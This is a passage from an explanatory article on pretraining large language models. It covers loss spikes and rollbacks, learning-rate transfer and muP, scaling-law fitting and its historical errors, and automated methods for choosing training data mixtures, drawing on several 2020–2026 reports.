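| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
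| 375B, mixture of experts, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, mixture of experts, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

Most of these spikes were short. In phase 1 of the largest model, half of the spikes on the final path lasted four steps or fewer. The counts for discarded branches are partly inflated, because a spike that recurs after a restart is counted again. Rolling back still wasted a lot of training. The largest model's deepest rollback discarded about 141 billion tokens, just under 1% of its total.

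The table offers little evidence that bad text causes most spikes. The 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate and weight decay, yet the 3.7B model had 225 spikes on its final path and the 36B model had 30. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches and had 403 and 100 spikes, although their learning rates differed. These comparisons are rough because the method adjusts to each run's noise level.

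Model size also does not determine how unstable a run will be, since the 7B model needed many more rollbacks than the 32B. Giving v a short memory did not prevent spikes either, since all six models used β2 = 0.95. Four of them, including the 7B, also had a modified normalization that limits the size of individual signals inside the model. *K2-Horizon* credits this change with making training substantially more stable, but the 7B still needed 43 rollbacks.

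The K2 team suspects that spikes continued late into training because the learning rate was held constant. The 0.9B model was the only one whose learning rate fell during pretraining, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. For the other models, whose learning rate stayed at its peak, the share was between 43% and 67%. However, the 0.9B model also differed from the others in size and vocabulary.

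MAI-Base-1 had a much smoother run than the K2 team's largest model, although it was more than twice the size. Its developers got past the early spikes without skipping any text or changing any settings. It is hard to tell which choice made the run smoother, because it differed from the K2 team's in several ways, including a smaller β2, a falling learning rate and batches four times as large. The teams also reported spikes differently. Microsoft AI mentions "several" on its loss curve, whereas the K2 team's method detects jumps that last a single step.

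### Waiting, rolling back or changing the recipe

Someone has to choose the thresholds even for an automatic detector. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the monitor checked the log every half hour and restarted the run if it found ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2. These thresholds suit only one range of losses. The average loss was about 0.88 at the end of phase 1, but it was 1.10 just after the data changed and still 0.98 at the end of phase 2, which is above the lower threshold even though nothing was wrong. *K2-Horizon* therefore warns that developers must reset the thresholds if the usual loss changes.

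Watching the length of the gradient gives engineers almost no time to act before a spike, though they may have other clues. The K2 team tested this signal statistically on its largest model. Each standard deviation of increase in gradient length during the last ten steps before a spike nearly doubled the odds of one, but by then the spike may already have begun. Between 11 and 100 steps beforehand, gradient length had no measurable predictive value.

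When a spike occurs, they have to decide how far to go back. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The monitor restarted the run from step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at nearly the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but it meant repeating about 117 billion tokens of training. New spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. Assuming the replays used the same text in the same order, these recoveries agree with Google's finding for PaLM that whether a batch causes a spike depends on the model's state when it trains on that batch.

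The K2 team deliberately gave the monitor no rule for repeated failures at the same step. An engineer infers from them that something is wrong with the checkpoint and chooses how far to roll back. That choice may not require much expertise. A program that doubled the rollback distance after every few failures might have done as well, and would have avoided forty restarts from the same place.

Deciding when to leave a spike alone is harder to turn into a rule. Bai and colleagues classify spikes as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic, and think developers should sometimes let a spike run its course. But they consider telling these kinds apart an unsolved problem. The K2 team's rule about width is a practical substitute, based on what the team had seen in its own runs. A spike can also come from an error in the code, and waiting won't fix that.

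Changing the recipe is the most drastic response, and time-bomb spikes may require it, because going back a few thousand steps may not help if the logits have been drifting since the start. The problem is also hard to see in the loss beforehand. Chen and colleagues trained two models with 404 million parameters whose losses were almost identical for most of the run, until the one with the higher learning rate failed. Its logits grew faster as the loss rose. An engineer who notices growing logits earlier has to judge whether they will become dangerous before the run ends. Lowering the learning rate should slow the drift, but it may also slow learning. An engineer can tell within a few hundred steps whether a rollback has got the run past the trouble, but finding out what would have happened without a recipe change requires training the model again with the old recipe, which is rarely affordable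 at full size.

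## Setting hyperparameters and fitting scaling laws

A stable run can still waste much of its computing power if its settings are poor. In *Towards Guided Descent*, a thesis on optimizers, Nagwekar (2025) writes that training algorithms often seem more like "carefully tuned recipes" than principled mathematics. Developers of small models find good settings by trying many, but training a frontier model at ten different learning rates is too expensive. Practitioners long relied on two rules of thumb: larger models need smaller learning rates, and a change that helps at several small sizes will probably help at a large one. Researchers have since turned both rules into formulas, although they still disagree about some of the exponents.

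### Why width changes the best learning rate

A model's width, n, is the number of entries in the list that represents each token inside it. MAI-Base-1 has a width of 6,656. A hidden layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, so each entry of its output is a sum of n terms:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are inputs with a typical size of 1, and the w's are weights, which developers initialize at random with a typical size of 1/√n. The terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is typically only about √n times the size of one term. The typical size of h is therefore √n × 1/√n = 1, whatever the width.

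Training upsets this balance because Adam's steps, of about η per parameter, are coordinated. To lower h, Adam reduces the weights whose inputs are positive and raises those whose inputs are negative, so the n changes add up and move h by about nη.

With a learning rate η of 0.001, one step changes h by about 0.26 in a model of width 256, which is moderate given that h is about 1. In a model of width 8,192, the same learning rate changes h by about 8, far more than the value the layer had computed before. Keeping the change constant requires scaling η as 1/n, where n is the width. The second model is 32 times as wide, so the developer divides η by 32, to about 0.00003, and each step again changes h by about 0.26.

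This argument applies to hidden layers but not to the embedding table, which stores one list of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up a list without summing over n, so the embeddings can keep the same learning rate at any width. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, gives a rule of this kind for each part of the model. It aims to make every layer's output change by a similar amount per step at any width. A developer can then find the best learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one, which practitioners call hyperparameter transfer.

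In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI demonstrated this at a commercially relevant size in *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took about 7% as much compute as the final training run.

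### Which part of muP does the work

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that the theory behind muP rests on assumptions that real training runs violate. The theory assumes that the width is large compared with the number of steps, but MAI-Base-1 took about 224,000 pretraining steps. It also assumes that the weight changes align fully with the inputs, as in the sum above, but in practice the alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete.

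To find out why muP works anyway, Kalra and Barkeshli compared it with ordinary scaling, which uses one learning rate for the whole model and lowers it as the model gets wider. With AdamW, the two schemes differ in four settings: the embedding learning rate, the normalization-layer learning rate, the initial size of the output head, and the number that divides the attention scores. They tested all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048.

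Almost all of muP's advantage came from how it sets the embedding learning rate. Ordinary scaling produced noisy losses, and a fitted curve predicted them with about three times the error it had under muP. Raising only the embedding learning rate to muP's value removed the noise and made transfer about as good as under full muP. Lowering only that rate in muP brought the noise back. In the example above, a single learning rate that falls 32-fold to suit the hidden layers also slows the embeddings 32-fold unnecessarily.

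This instability is surprising because a lower learning rate usually makes training more stable. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that slow-learning embeddings may be an overlooked cause of instability in practice. If they are right, a developer can replace most of muP with a single correction. But muP's four changes interact. Adopting muP's attention scaling alone made ordinary transfer more fragile, and so did removing it from muP. The models also had at most about a billion parameters, and each configuration ran only once.

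### Correcting for length, depth, experts and weight decay

A proxy run is usually much shorter than the final run as well as narrower, and longer runs need lower learning rates. There is no settled theory of why. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs of a 208-million-parameter model on between 10 and 166 billion tokens. The best learning rate scaled as the number of tokens to the power −0.32, so training on ten times as many tokens roughly halves it.

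The experiment used a version of Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit instead of scaling every entry separately. This version also rescales each matrix to a fixed overall size after every update. Bjorck and colleagues had previously measured the same exponent for AdamW, with different models and data. The agreement makes the rule more credible, but a run of 30 trillion tokens is still far beyond the tested range.

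Depth raises a problem similar to the one width raises. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running signal, so a model with L blocks sums L contributions, and developers multiply each by a small factor to keep the total steady. A factor of 1/√L would be small enough if the contributions were unrelated, because they would partly cancel. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that transformers need 1/L instead.

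Their reason is that each block contains at least two weight matrices in a row, and training changes both. With a multiplier of 1/√L, each matrix can change by only about 1/√L per step, relative to its size, before the total change over all blocks becomes too large. The joint effect of changing both matrices is then the product of three factors of 1/√L in each block, which sums to 1/√L over L blocks and so shrinks as the model gets deeper. With a multiplier of 1/L, each matrix can change in proportion to its size, and the joint effect does not shrink with depth.

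In tests on GPT-2-style models, Zheng and colleagues found that settings transferred reliably with 1/L but often failed to with 1/√L. The hypersphere experiments, however, used 1/√L and also lowered the learning rate as 1/√L, and the best base rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 from 8 to 24 layers. Without the correction, it halved from 0.016 to 0.008. The two groups used different optimizers and models, so both results may be right, but a developer with a different setup can't simply look up which scaling to use.

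In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, the best learning rate stayed between 0.012 and 0.016 while the ratio of total to active experts rose 32-fold and the active size remained constant. The number of experts each token uses, k, affects the strength of the signal because a mixture-of-experts layer takes a weighted average of those experts' outputs. If the outputs are unrelated and the weights similar, the average shrinks as 1/√k, so the signal from sixteen experts is a quarter as strong as the signal from one. Taking the square root of each weight prevents this shrinkage and lowered the loss at every k tested.

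Weight decay is less settled. It shrinks every parameter by a small fraction, η × λ, at each step. Developers once used it to stop models from memorizing their training data, but in large models it mainly keeps training steady. Kalra and Barkeshli found that when tokens grew in proportion to parameters, stronger weight decay made the loss more sensitive to errors in the transferred learning rate.

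*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proposes multiplying the usual weight decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak. When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, ordinary decay has also fallen to a tenth, but Apte's has fallen to a hundredth. With this change, a mixture-of-experts model with 932 million parameters reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both runs used the same settings, so better tuning of the ordinary run might have narrowed the gap. The hypersphere method removes weight decay, because rescaling each matrix to a fixed size undoes the shrinkage almost completely.

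Apte also notes that developers have increasingly replaced AdamW with Muon since 2025. Someone has to recheck the exponents after each such change, so written rules in this field can go out of date within a year or two.

### Fitting the learning rate directly

A developer can also skip the theory and measure how the best learning rate changes. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at a range of learning rates. For each size they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point. A separate curve extrapolated the losses from about 120 billion tokens to 500 billion. They arrived at

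best rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Doubling the model lowers the rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. The exponent for data is close to the 0.32 of the other experiments. The difference still matters over long distances: going from 100 billion tokens to 30 trillion, one exponent divides the rate by about 6 and the other by about 7.

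Zhou and colleagues then compared this formula with muP. For muP, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter model and applied published corrections for width, depth, weight decay and length. They used each method to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula did better at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality text, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with muP on an English multiple-choice exam, and 42.8% and 40.6% on a similar exam in Chinese.

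Some researchers think newer architectures have already solved the problem that muP was meant to solve. Their wide models showed no sign of runaway attention scores under ordinary scaling until they removed query-key normalization, which limits those scores. The scores then blew up, as muP's theory predicts.

They also searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, the output head, the hidden layers and the component that assigns tokens to experts. This gained almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result on embeddings. One possible reason is that the fitted rate falls more slowly than 1/n. In a model twice as wide and twice as deep, with about eight times the parameters, it falls by 37% rather than the 50% that 1/n would give, so the embeddings' learning slows less.

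The comparison is good evidence against relying on muP without checking it, but weaker evidence that muP fails in general. The muP side depended on a chain of corrections, any of which could be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested only mixture-of-experts models under one type of learning-rate schedule. They also extrapolated their formula only about four times beyond its data in model size and in tokens, whereas the 2022 demonstration transferred settings to a model almost 170 times larger.

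With either method, a search on small models replaces an expert's guess at the learning rate for the large one. A modest search is enough because loss changes little near the best rate. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, five trial rates located the optimum to within about 4%, and an error of that size changed the estimated best loss by about 0.001.

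### Turning a difference in loss into compute

A scaling law predicts loss from the resources that go into training. Microsoft AI fits this one to its existing recipe, the baseline:

L = A · C^(−α) + E

C is the compute used for training, usually measured in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A sets the size of the loss that compute can remove, and α sets how fast that loss falls as compute increases.

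The formula helps developers compare recipes because a difference in loss is hard to interpret on its own. For a candidate with loss L′ and cost C′, solving the formula for C gives Microsoft's ratio of baseline to candidate compute at equal loss:

efficiency gain = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α) / C′

If A = 1, α = 0.1 and E = 1.5, and both runs use one unit of compute, the baseline's loss is 2.50. If the candidate's loss is 2.48, the baseline would need (1/0.98)^10, or about 1.22, times as much compute to match it. An improvement of less than 1% in loss is therefore equivalent to about 22% more compute.

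The same arithmetic magnifies small errors in the measured loss. If the candidate's true loss could be 0.005 higher or lower, the gain could be anywhere from 1.16 to 1.29. Uncertainty in the fitted curve also matters, since the same two losses give a gain of 1.29 if α is 0.08 instead of 0.1. A team that adopts every change with an apparent gain of 1.03 may therefore be mistaking noise for improvement, unless its measurements are very precise or the gain recurs at several sizes.

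### A ladder of models

In the ladder that Microsoft AI uses for this, the number of layers fixes almost every other dimension, so someone testing an idea doesn't have to design each model afresh. The width is always 256/3 times the number of layers, for example. Five of the eight sizes are:

| Layers | Width | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 365 million | 3.9 billion |
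| 24 | 2,048 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion |
| 42 | 3,584 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion |
| 66 | 5,632 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion |
| 78 | 6,656 | 35.6 billion | 1,015 billion |

Within an experiment, the number of training tokens per active parameter stays constant. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows as the square of the number of active parameters. The largest model in the table has about 100 times as many active parameters as the smallest and would take nearly 10,000 times as much compute.

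Most experiments therefore use the smaller models in the ladder. Microsoft AI used models of 12 to 30 layers to compare putting experts in every second layer, as its own layout does, with putting them in every layer. Architecture experiments usually train on 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while MAI-Base-1 trained on about 865. On those figures, the main run took roughly a thousand times as much compute as the largest model in that comparison. Results from the ladder support the assumption that a trend will continue to that scale, but cannot confirm it.

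The comparison of layouts also depended on whether the team counted arithmetic operations or training time. With an extra expert that every token used, putting experts in every layer gave a gain of 1.03 measured by operations but 0.82 measured by training time, because that layout ran more slowly on Microsoft's hardware and software. The team usually counts operations, since engineers have had years to speed up established designs and a new one may only need the same attention. In this case it used training time. The team can calculate both gains with a formula, but somebody has to judge whether engineers could make the slower design fast enough to be worth using.

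### How scaling laws go wrong

The best-known scaling laws disagreed about how large a model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, for a given amount of compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) found a power of about 0.5. With a hundred times as much compute, the first rule calls for a model about 29 times as large and about 3.5 times as much text, while the second calls for about ten times as much of each.

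Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Hoffmann's team suspected that Kaplan's team had erred by using a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of each run.

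*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result, then changing the method until the result agreed with Hoffmann's. Three changes accounted for the difference, and learning-rate decay was not essential to the agreement.

- They counted the compute of the output head, which Kaplan's team had left out. This hardly matters in a large model but dominates a tiny one. A model with four layers, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 million parameters in its layers and 13 million in its head.
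- They shortened the warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises to its peak. Kaplan's team had used the same number of warm-up steps at every size, which took up too much of the short runs.
- They tuned the optimizer's settings separately for each size.

All three problems distorted the results for small models more than for large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Kaplan's paper gave the length of the warm-up, so readers had the number for four years without knowing how much it mattered. Collins found the same with the sapphire measurements, where a book had shown the short thread without indicating that its length was important.

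Hoffmann's paper also had an error. It estimated the best model size in three ways. For Gopher's compute budget, two gave between 60 and 70 billion parameters, but the third, which fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data, gave about 40 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from one of the paper's graphs and refitted the formula. Their version implies about 70 billion, in line with the other two methods.

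The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The published uncertainty ranges were a clue, because ranges that narrow would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs, and the team had probably made fewer than 500. The main conclusion held up because Hoffmann and colleagues had used three methods and trained a large model to check it. A developer who relied only on the formula from the third method would have built too small a model.

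Even a correct fit can leave E uncertain, because nobody can measure it by training with unlimited compute. The curve in the earlier example, with A = 1, α = 0.1 and E = 1.5, gives the same loss at 1 unit of compute as a curve with A = 0.9, α = 0.111 and E = 1.6. At 10 units, the two differ by only 0.0027. At 1,000 units they differ by 0.017, which on the first curve corresponds to more than a quarter of the compute.

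The fits in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* show how large this uncertainty can be. Three ways of training similar models on the same corpus gave values of E of 0.85, 1.23 and 1.62. If E measured only how unpredictable the text is, these values should have agreed. Each curve was fitted to five model sizes, too few to separate E reliably from the other two constants.

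Those experiments also show how poor hyperparameters can spoil a comparison. With its corrections for depth and training length, the hypersphere optimizer matched a standard Muon recipe at the smallest size and was 1.58 times as efficient at the largest. Without them, it kept pace with Muon at intermediate sizes, then fell to 0.70 times Muon's efficiency. A team that reused the small model's learning rate would have rejected a good optimizer. Every point on a scaling curve needs settings close to the best for its size, so hyperparameter transfer has to work before anyone can trust the curve.

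### What the formulas leave to the practitioner

The simplest scaling laws assume that a developer wants the lowest loss for a given training budget. A developer who plans to serve a model to millions of people has a reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. Microsoft AI says it usually trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, well above the range it considers near-optimal for training alone. Choosing this ratio requires forecasting how much people will use the model.

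Teams also have to weigh higher efficiency against practical constraints. At the largest size it tested, Microsoft AI measured an efficiency gain of about 1.19 with 512 experts per layer and 1.35 with 1,024, compared with 256. It chose 512 to balance the model's quality against the efficiency of training and running it. A team must also decide which evaluations make up the loss it is trying to lower, and whether a ranking from small models will hold for larger ones, which is especially doubtful for data mixtures.

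Many hyperparameters have no accepted scaling rule. Microsoft AI set weight decay to 0.1 for most of MAI-Base-1, but to 0.01 for the attention weights and 0.005 for the embeddings. It explains that these parameters benefit less from weight decay, but doesn't derive either number. It also gives no formula for its peak learning rate of 0.0002. A program could search for these values on small models, but the settings interact, so someone still has to choose which few to vary.

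## Choosing the mixture of training data

The data mixture, meaning the share of training text that comes from each source, is harder to search than the learning rate. A program can find a good learning rate by trying a handful of values on small models, but a mixture has a separate share to set for every source, and Microsoft AI had hundreds of sources to weigh for MAI-Base-1.

Experienced people often guess wrong about which sources help. Hugging Face gives the example of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. Adding the papers to the training data doesn't produce better models and can make small ones worse, even though they seem like an obvious way to make a model better at science. Hugging Face attributes this to the papers being highly specialized and sharing a narrow academic style, whereas models learn best from varied text. A developer can discover this only by training models with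 and without the papers, not by reading them.

Developers who can't run many experiments use simple rules, which Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) survey in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*. Uniform sampling gives every source the same share, and proportional sampling gives each source a share that matches its size. Temperature sampling lies between the two. It raises each proportional share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so with T = 2, shares of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. Developers of multilingual models have used values of T from 1.43 to 3.33. UniMax divides training evenly but limits how often any source repeats. These rules need almost no computation and remain the usual starting point, but they don't account for what the model learns from each source.

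### Learning the mixture from small models

The automated alternative treats the choice as a prediction problem:

1. Choose a starting mixture and generate dozens or hundreds of random variations on it.
2. Train a small proxy model on each variation and keep everything else the same.
3. Score each proxy by its loss on held-out text or its results on tests.
4. Fit a function that predicts the score from the shares.
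5. Use the function to score a very large number of untried mixtures, and pick the best.
6. Train larger models on a few of the best candidates to check the prediction.

Step 5 takes little compute because scoring a mixture with the function requires no training. The function has to be nonlinear, because with a linear function, which adds a fixed amount for each percentage point of a source, the best-scoring mixture would always consist entirely of the source with the largest coefficient. Developers often use LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and can represent diminishing returns.

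RegMix (Liu et al., 2025) works this way. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) needs far fewer models. It trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model while raising the share of any source on which the second model does worse than the reference. This comparison keeps the method from favouring text that is merely hard to predict.

Both methods choose one mixture for the whole run. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends RegMix to mixtures that change during training. RegMix uses only the final loss of each proxy run, while RegMix-D uses the whole loss curve. It fits a function that predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the current step, mixture and loss. At each of five points in the run, it switches to the mixture it predicts will lower the loss most by the next point. It can plan the whole schedule in advance or choose each mixture during training, using the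 large model's actual loss.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens from a 17-source version of the Pile, a public corpus. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

| Method | Small models | Cost of small models, in GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile's original shares | none | none | 44.80% |
| DoReMi | reference and proxy | not reported | 47.10% |
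| RegMix | 512 | about 256 | 47.41% |
| RegMix-D, adjusted during training | 128 | about 64 | 48.15% |
| RegMix-D, adjusted during training | 512 | about 256 | 48.44% |

All three methods beat the original shares by more than two points. The differences between them are less certain because Zhao and colleagues trained only one large model per mixture, and the 0.3 points between DoReMi and RegMix could easily be chance. They also tried 26 variants of RegMix-D, and all beat RegMix, some by less than 0.1 points. This makes it more likely that RegMix-D has a real advantage, but every variant was compared with the same single RegMix run.

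RegMix's 512 proxy models had only a million parameters each, but together they took more computing time than the target model, which needed about 174 GPU-hours. A search this large makes little sense for a target model that small, but it would add very little to the compute needed for a frontier model, which takes many thousands of times as much to train.

### How well short runs rank mixtures

The method works only if mixtures that do well on small models also do well on large ones. Microsoft AI had already seen this assumption fail when its code-heavy mixture overtook the science-heavy one partway through a long run.

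Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, measured how well short runs rank data mixtures. They trained 96 reference models on 50 billion tokens each, with randomly chosen mixtures, and compared their ranking with that of proxies trained on 2 billion tokens. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.85 for mathematics and 0.60 for code, but only 0.12 for general tests. Among the best quarter of the mixtures, which a developer has to choose between, it averaged 0.20. The short runs were therefore good at rejecting poor mixtures but not at picking the best one. Training the proxies on 12 billion tokens raised the correlation among the best quarter to 0.57, but took six times as much compute.

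Li and colleagues propose a substitute that takes less compute. They train one model per source, all from the same starting point, then average the models' parameters in the proportions of the mixture they want to test. The averaged model stands in for one trained on that mixture. This works when further training changes the parameters only slightly, because the changes from different sources then roughly add up. With seven models trained on 30 billion tokens each, the method ranked mixtures about as well as the 12-billion-token proxies with less than a sixth of the training. Li and colleagues adapted the rival methods to their own setup, so the size of this advantage still needs an independent check.

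### Poolside's AutoMixer

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes models for programming, moved from a hand-designed mixture to an automated one. Its staff designed the mixture for the larger model, M.1, by hand, and later concluded that it repeated the best sources too often and divided the rest of the training budget poorly. For the next model, XS.2, which has 3 billion active parameters, Poolside built a program called AutoMixer.

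AutoMixer starts from a hand-designed mixture, x₀, and trains about 60 proxies on variations of it. Each proxy has about 0.5 billion parameters and trains on about 60 billion tokens, drawn from more than 50 groups of datasets. The program fits a separate function for each of five abilities, including coding and mathematical reasoning, then looks for the mixture x that maximizes

w₁f₁(x) + … + w₅f₅(x) − λ · D(x, x₀).

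Each f predicts the score for one ability, and each w is the weight Poolside gives that ability. D measures how far the mixture has moved from the starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving. D is the sum, over all groups, of the new share times the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old.

Sixty runs are very few for this many groups, since even a linear formula would need more than 50 coefficients. Without the penalty, errors in the fitted functions could lead the program to mixtures unlike any it had tried. The penalty also makes the result depend on the starting mixture x₀, which people chose. A dataset with no share in x₀ can never enter the mixture, because D would be infinite.

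Poolside tested the resulting mixture on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Compared with the hand-designed mixture, the score rose by 43% on HumanEval+, a programming test, and by 41% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are relative changes. AutoMixer had optimized for both tests, but the score also rose by 39% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that the search had not used. It fell by 6.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by about 1% on three tests of common sense. Measured by parameters times tokens, one round of 60 proxies takes about 2% of the computation used to pretrain XS.2, so even modest gains would justify the computation.

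### Why short runs hide repetition

The first fault of the M.1 mixture, too much repetition, barely shows in a short run. Microsoft's corpus contains about 300 billion distinct tokens of mathematics, which make up 5.4% of its mixture. In a proxy run as long as Poolside's, 60 billion tokens, the model would see 3.24 billion tokens of mathematics, about 1% of the set, and all of it would be new. In a run of 30 trillion tokens, the model sees 1.62 trillion and goes through the set more than five times. The proxy run therefore measures the value of fresh mathematics, although most of the mathematics in the final run is repeated. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as useful as new text, and that the benefit then diminishes.

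Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how badly this can mislead a developer. They mixed WikiText, which contains 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with ordinary web pages, and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on unseen WikiText articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or about five passes. Runs one-sixteenth as long pointed to a share of 100%, which meant only two passes over WikiText in a short run but would have meant 32 in the full run.

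Their correction is to shrink the sources along with the run. If a run has T tokens and gives a share h to a source of n tokens, the model passes over the source

T × h / n

times. Dividing both T and n by 16 leaves this number unchanged. When the short runs used only a sixteenth of WikiText, they came within 10 percentage points of the best share, instead of missing it by 85. In the mathematics example, the proxy run is 1/500 of the full length, so it should draw its mathematics from a sample of 600 million tokens.

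The correction made the prediction worse for a model of 30 million parameters, because the best mixture at that size used WikiText about 24 times and the sample contained too little distinct text. At 1.17 billion parameters, fitting a trend to uncorrected runs of three or four lengths eventually gave a better answer than the correction, but one run of each length together used 44% to 94% as many tokens as the full run. Zhou and colleagues also used at most three sources and only one kind of goal, a low loss on the high-quality text.

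These short runs used models of the same size as the final one, which is a more serious problem for frontier developers. The best number of passes fell from about 24 for the smallest model to about five for the two largest, so a small proxy with the correct amount of repetition could still lead developers to use too much of a scarce source in a large model. They also have to correct for model size, and this experiment doesn't provide a formula for that.

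Microsoft AI makes much the same correction for repetition in its ladder of models. It reduces the size of each source to imitate the repeated passes of the final run. This appears in one sentence of its report, which a reader could easily miss. Poolside also reduced the repetition itself by having language models rephrase documents from its smaller high-quality sources. About 13% of the XS.2 mixture was model-written text.

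### Microsoft's search

For the final mixture of MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI started from its previous best mixture and divided the corpus into about ten categories, such as code, science and general web pages. It then alternated between two searches. The local search varied the contents of one category, for example the balance between code files and records of changes to code, while keeping every category's share fixed. The global search varied the shares and kept the contents fixed. Each search involved far fewer variables than a search over hundreds of sources at once. However, this method can miss combinations that only work when contents and shares change together, which is presumably why the team alternated several times.

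The team allowed no dataset to repeat more than eight times. It then trained models on a few promising mixtures, using about 2.8 times as much compute as in the global search, and chose the best mixture. This time the best mixture stayed the same as compute increased. That is encouraging, but a 2.8-fold increase is small for testing whether a ranking holds.

| Source | Distinct tokens, in trillions | Share of training | Average passes |
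|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Other text in languages besides English | 8.1 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

The last two rows list equal amounts of text, but the model saw about nine times as much of one as of the other. Neither uniform nor proportional sampling would have produced a mixture like this.

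A fixed limit of eight passes is a crude safeguard, because some texts are easier to memorize than others. For mid-training, the team instead set limits by comparing two checkpoints from late in pretraining. For each source, it calculated what fraction of the improvement in loss came from tokens that the later checkpoint predicted almost with certainty. A large fraction suggests memorization or very repetitive text, so those sources got stricter limits.

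### Skill or a choice of goals

With these methods, a program can do much of the work of setting the shares, but people still decide what it should optimize, which sources to offer it and how to group them.

Microsoft AI minimized a weighted sum of losses on its private texts:

0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × other languages.

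The team trained 183 models on 61 mixtures at three sizes. At each size, the best mixtures formed a curve along which a lower loss on code meant a higher loss on web text. Experiments can find this curve, but they can't show that coding deserves half the weight, because that depends on what the developer wants the model for. A company with the same data and equally skilled staff could choose a different mixture if it wanted a multilingual assistant. For this part of the decision, an automated system would only need somebody to tell it the developer's goals.

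Putting a goal into numbers takes skill, however, because small differences in the formula can reverse the result. Li and colleagues compared equal shares with a mixture designed by hand. The hand-designed mixture scored 24.6% against 18.3% on code and 14.2% against 9.6% on mathematics, but 58.1% against 59.0% on general tests. Its average across the three was higher, at 32.3% against 29.0%. But Li and colleagues ranked each mixture against their 96 reference models and averaged the ranks, which put equal shares ahead. The 96 models scored so similarly on general tests that a loss of 0.9 points moved the hand-designed mixture from around 9th place to 94th. Someone who cared about programming and used the average rank without noticing this would choose the wrong mixture, even if the search itself worked perfectly.

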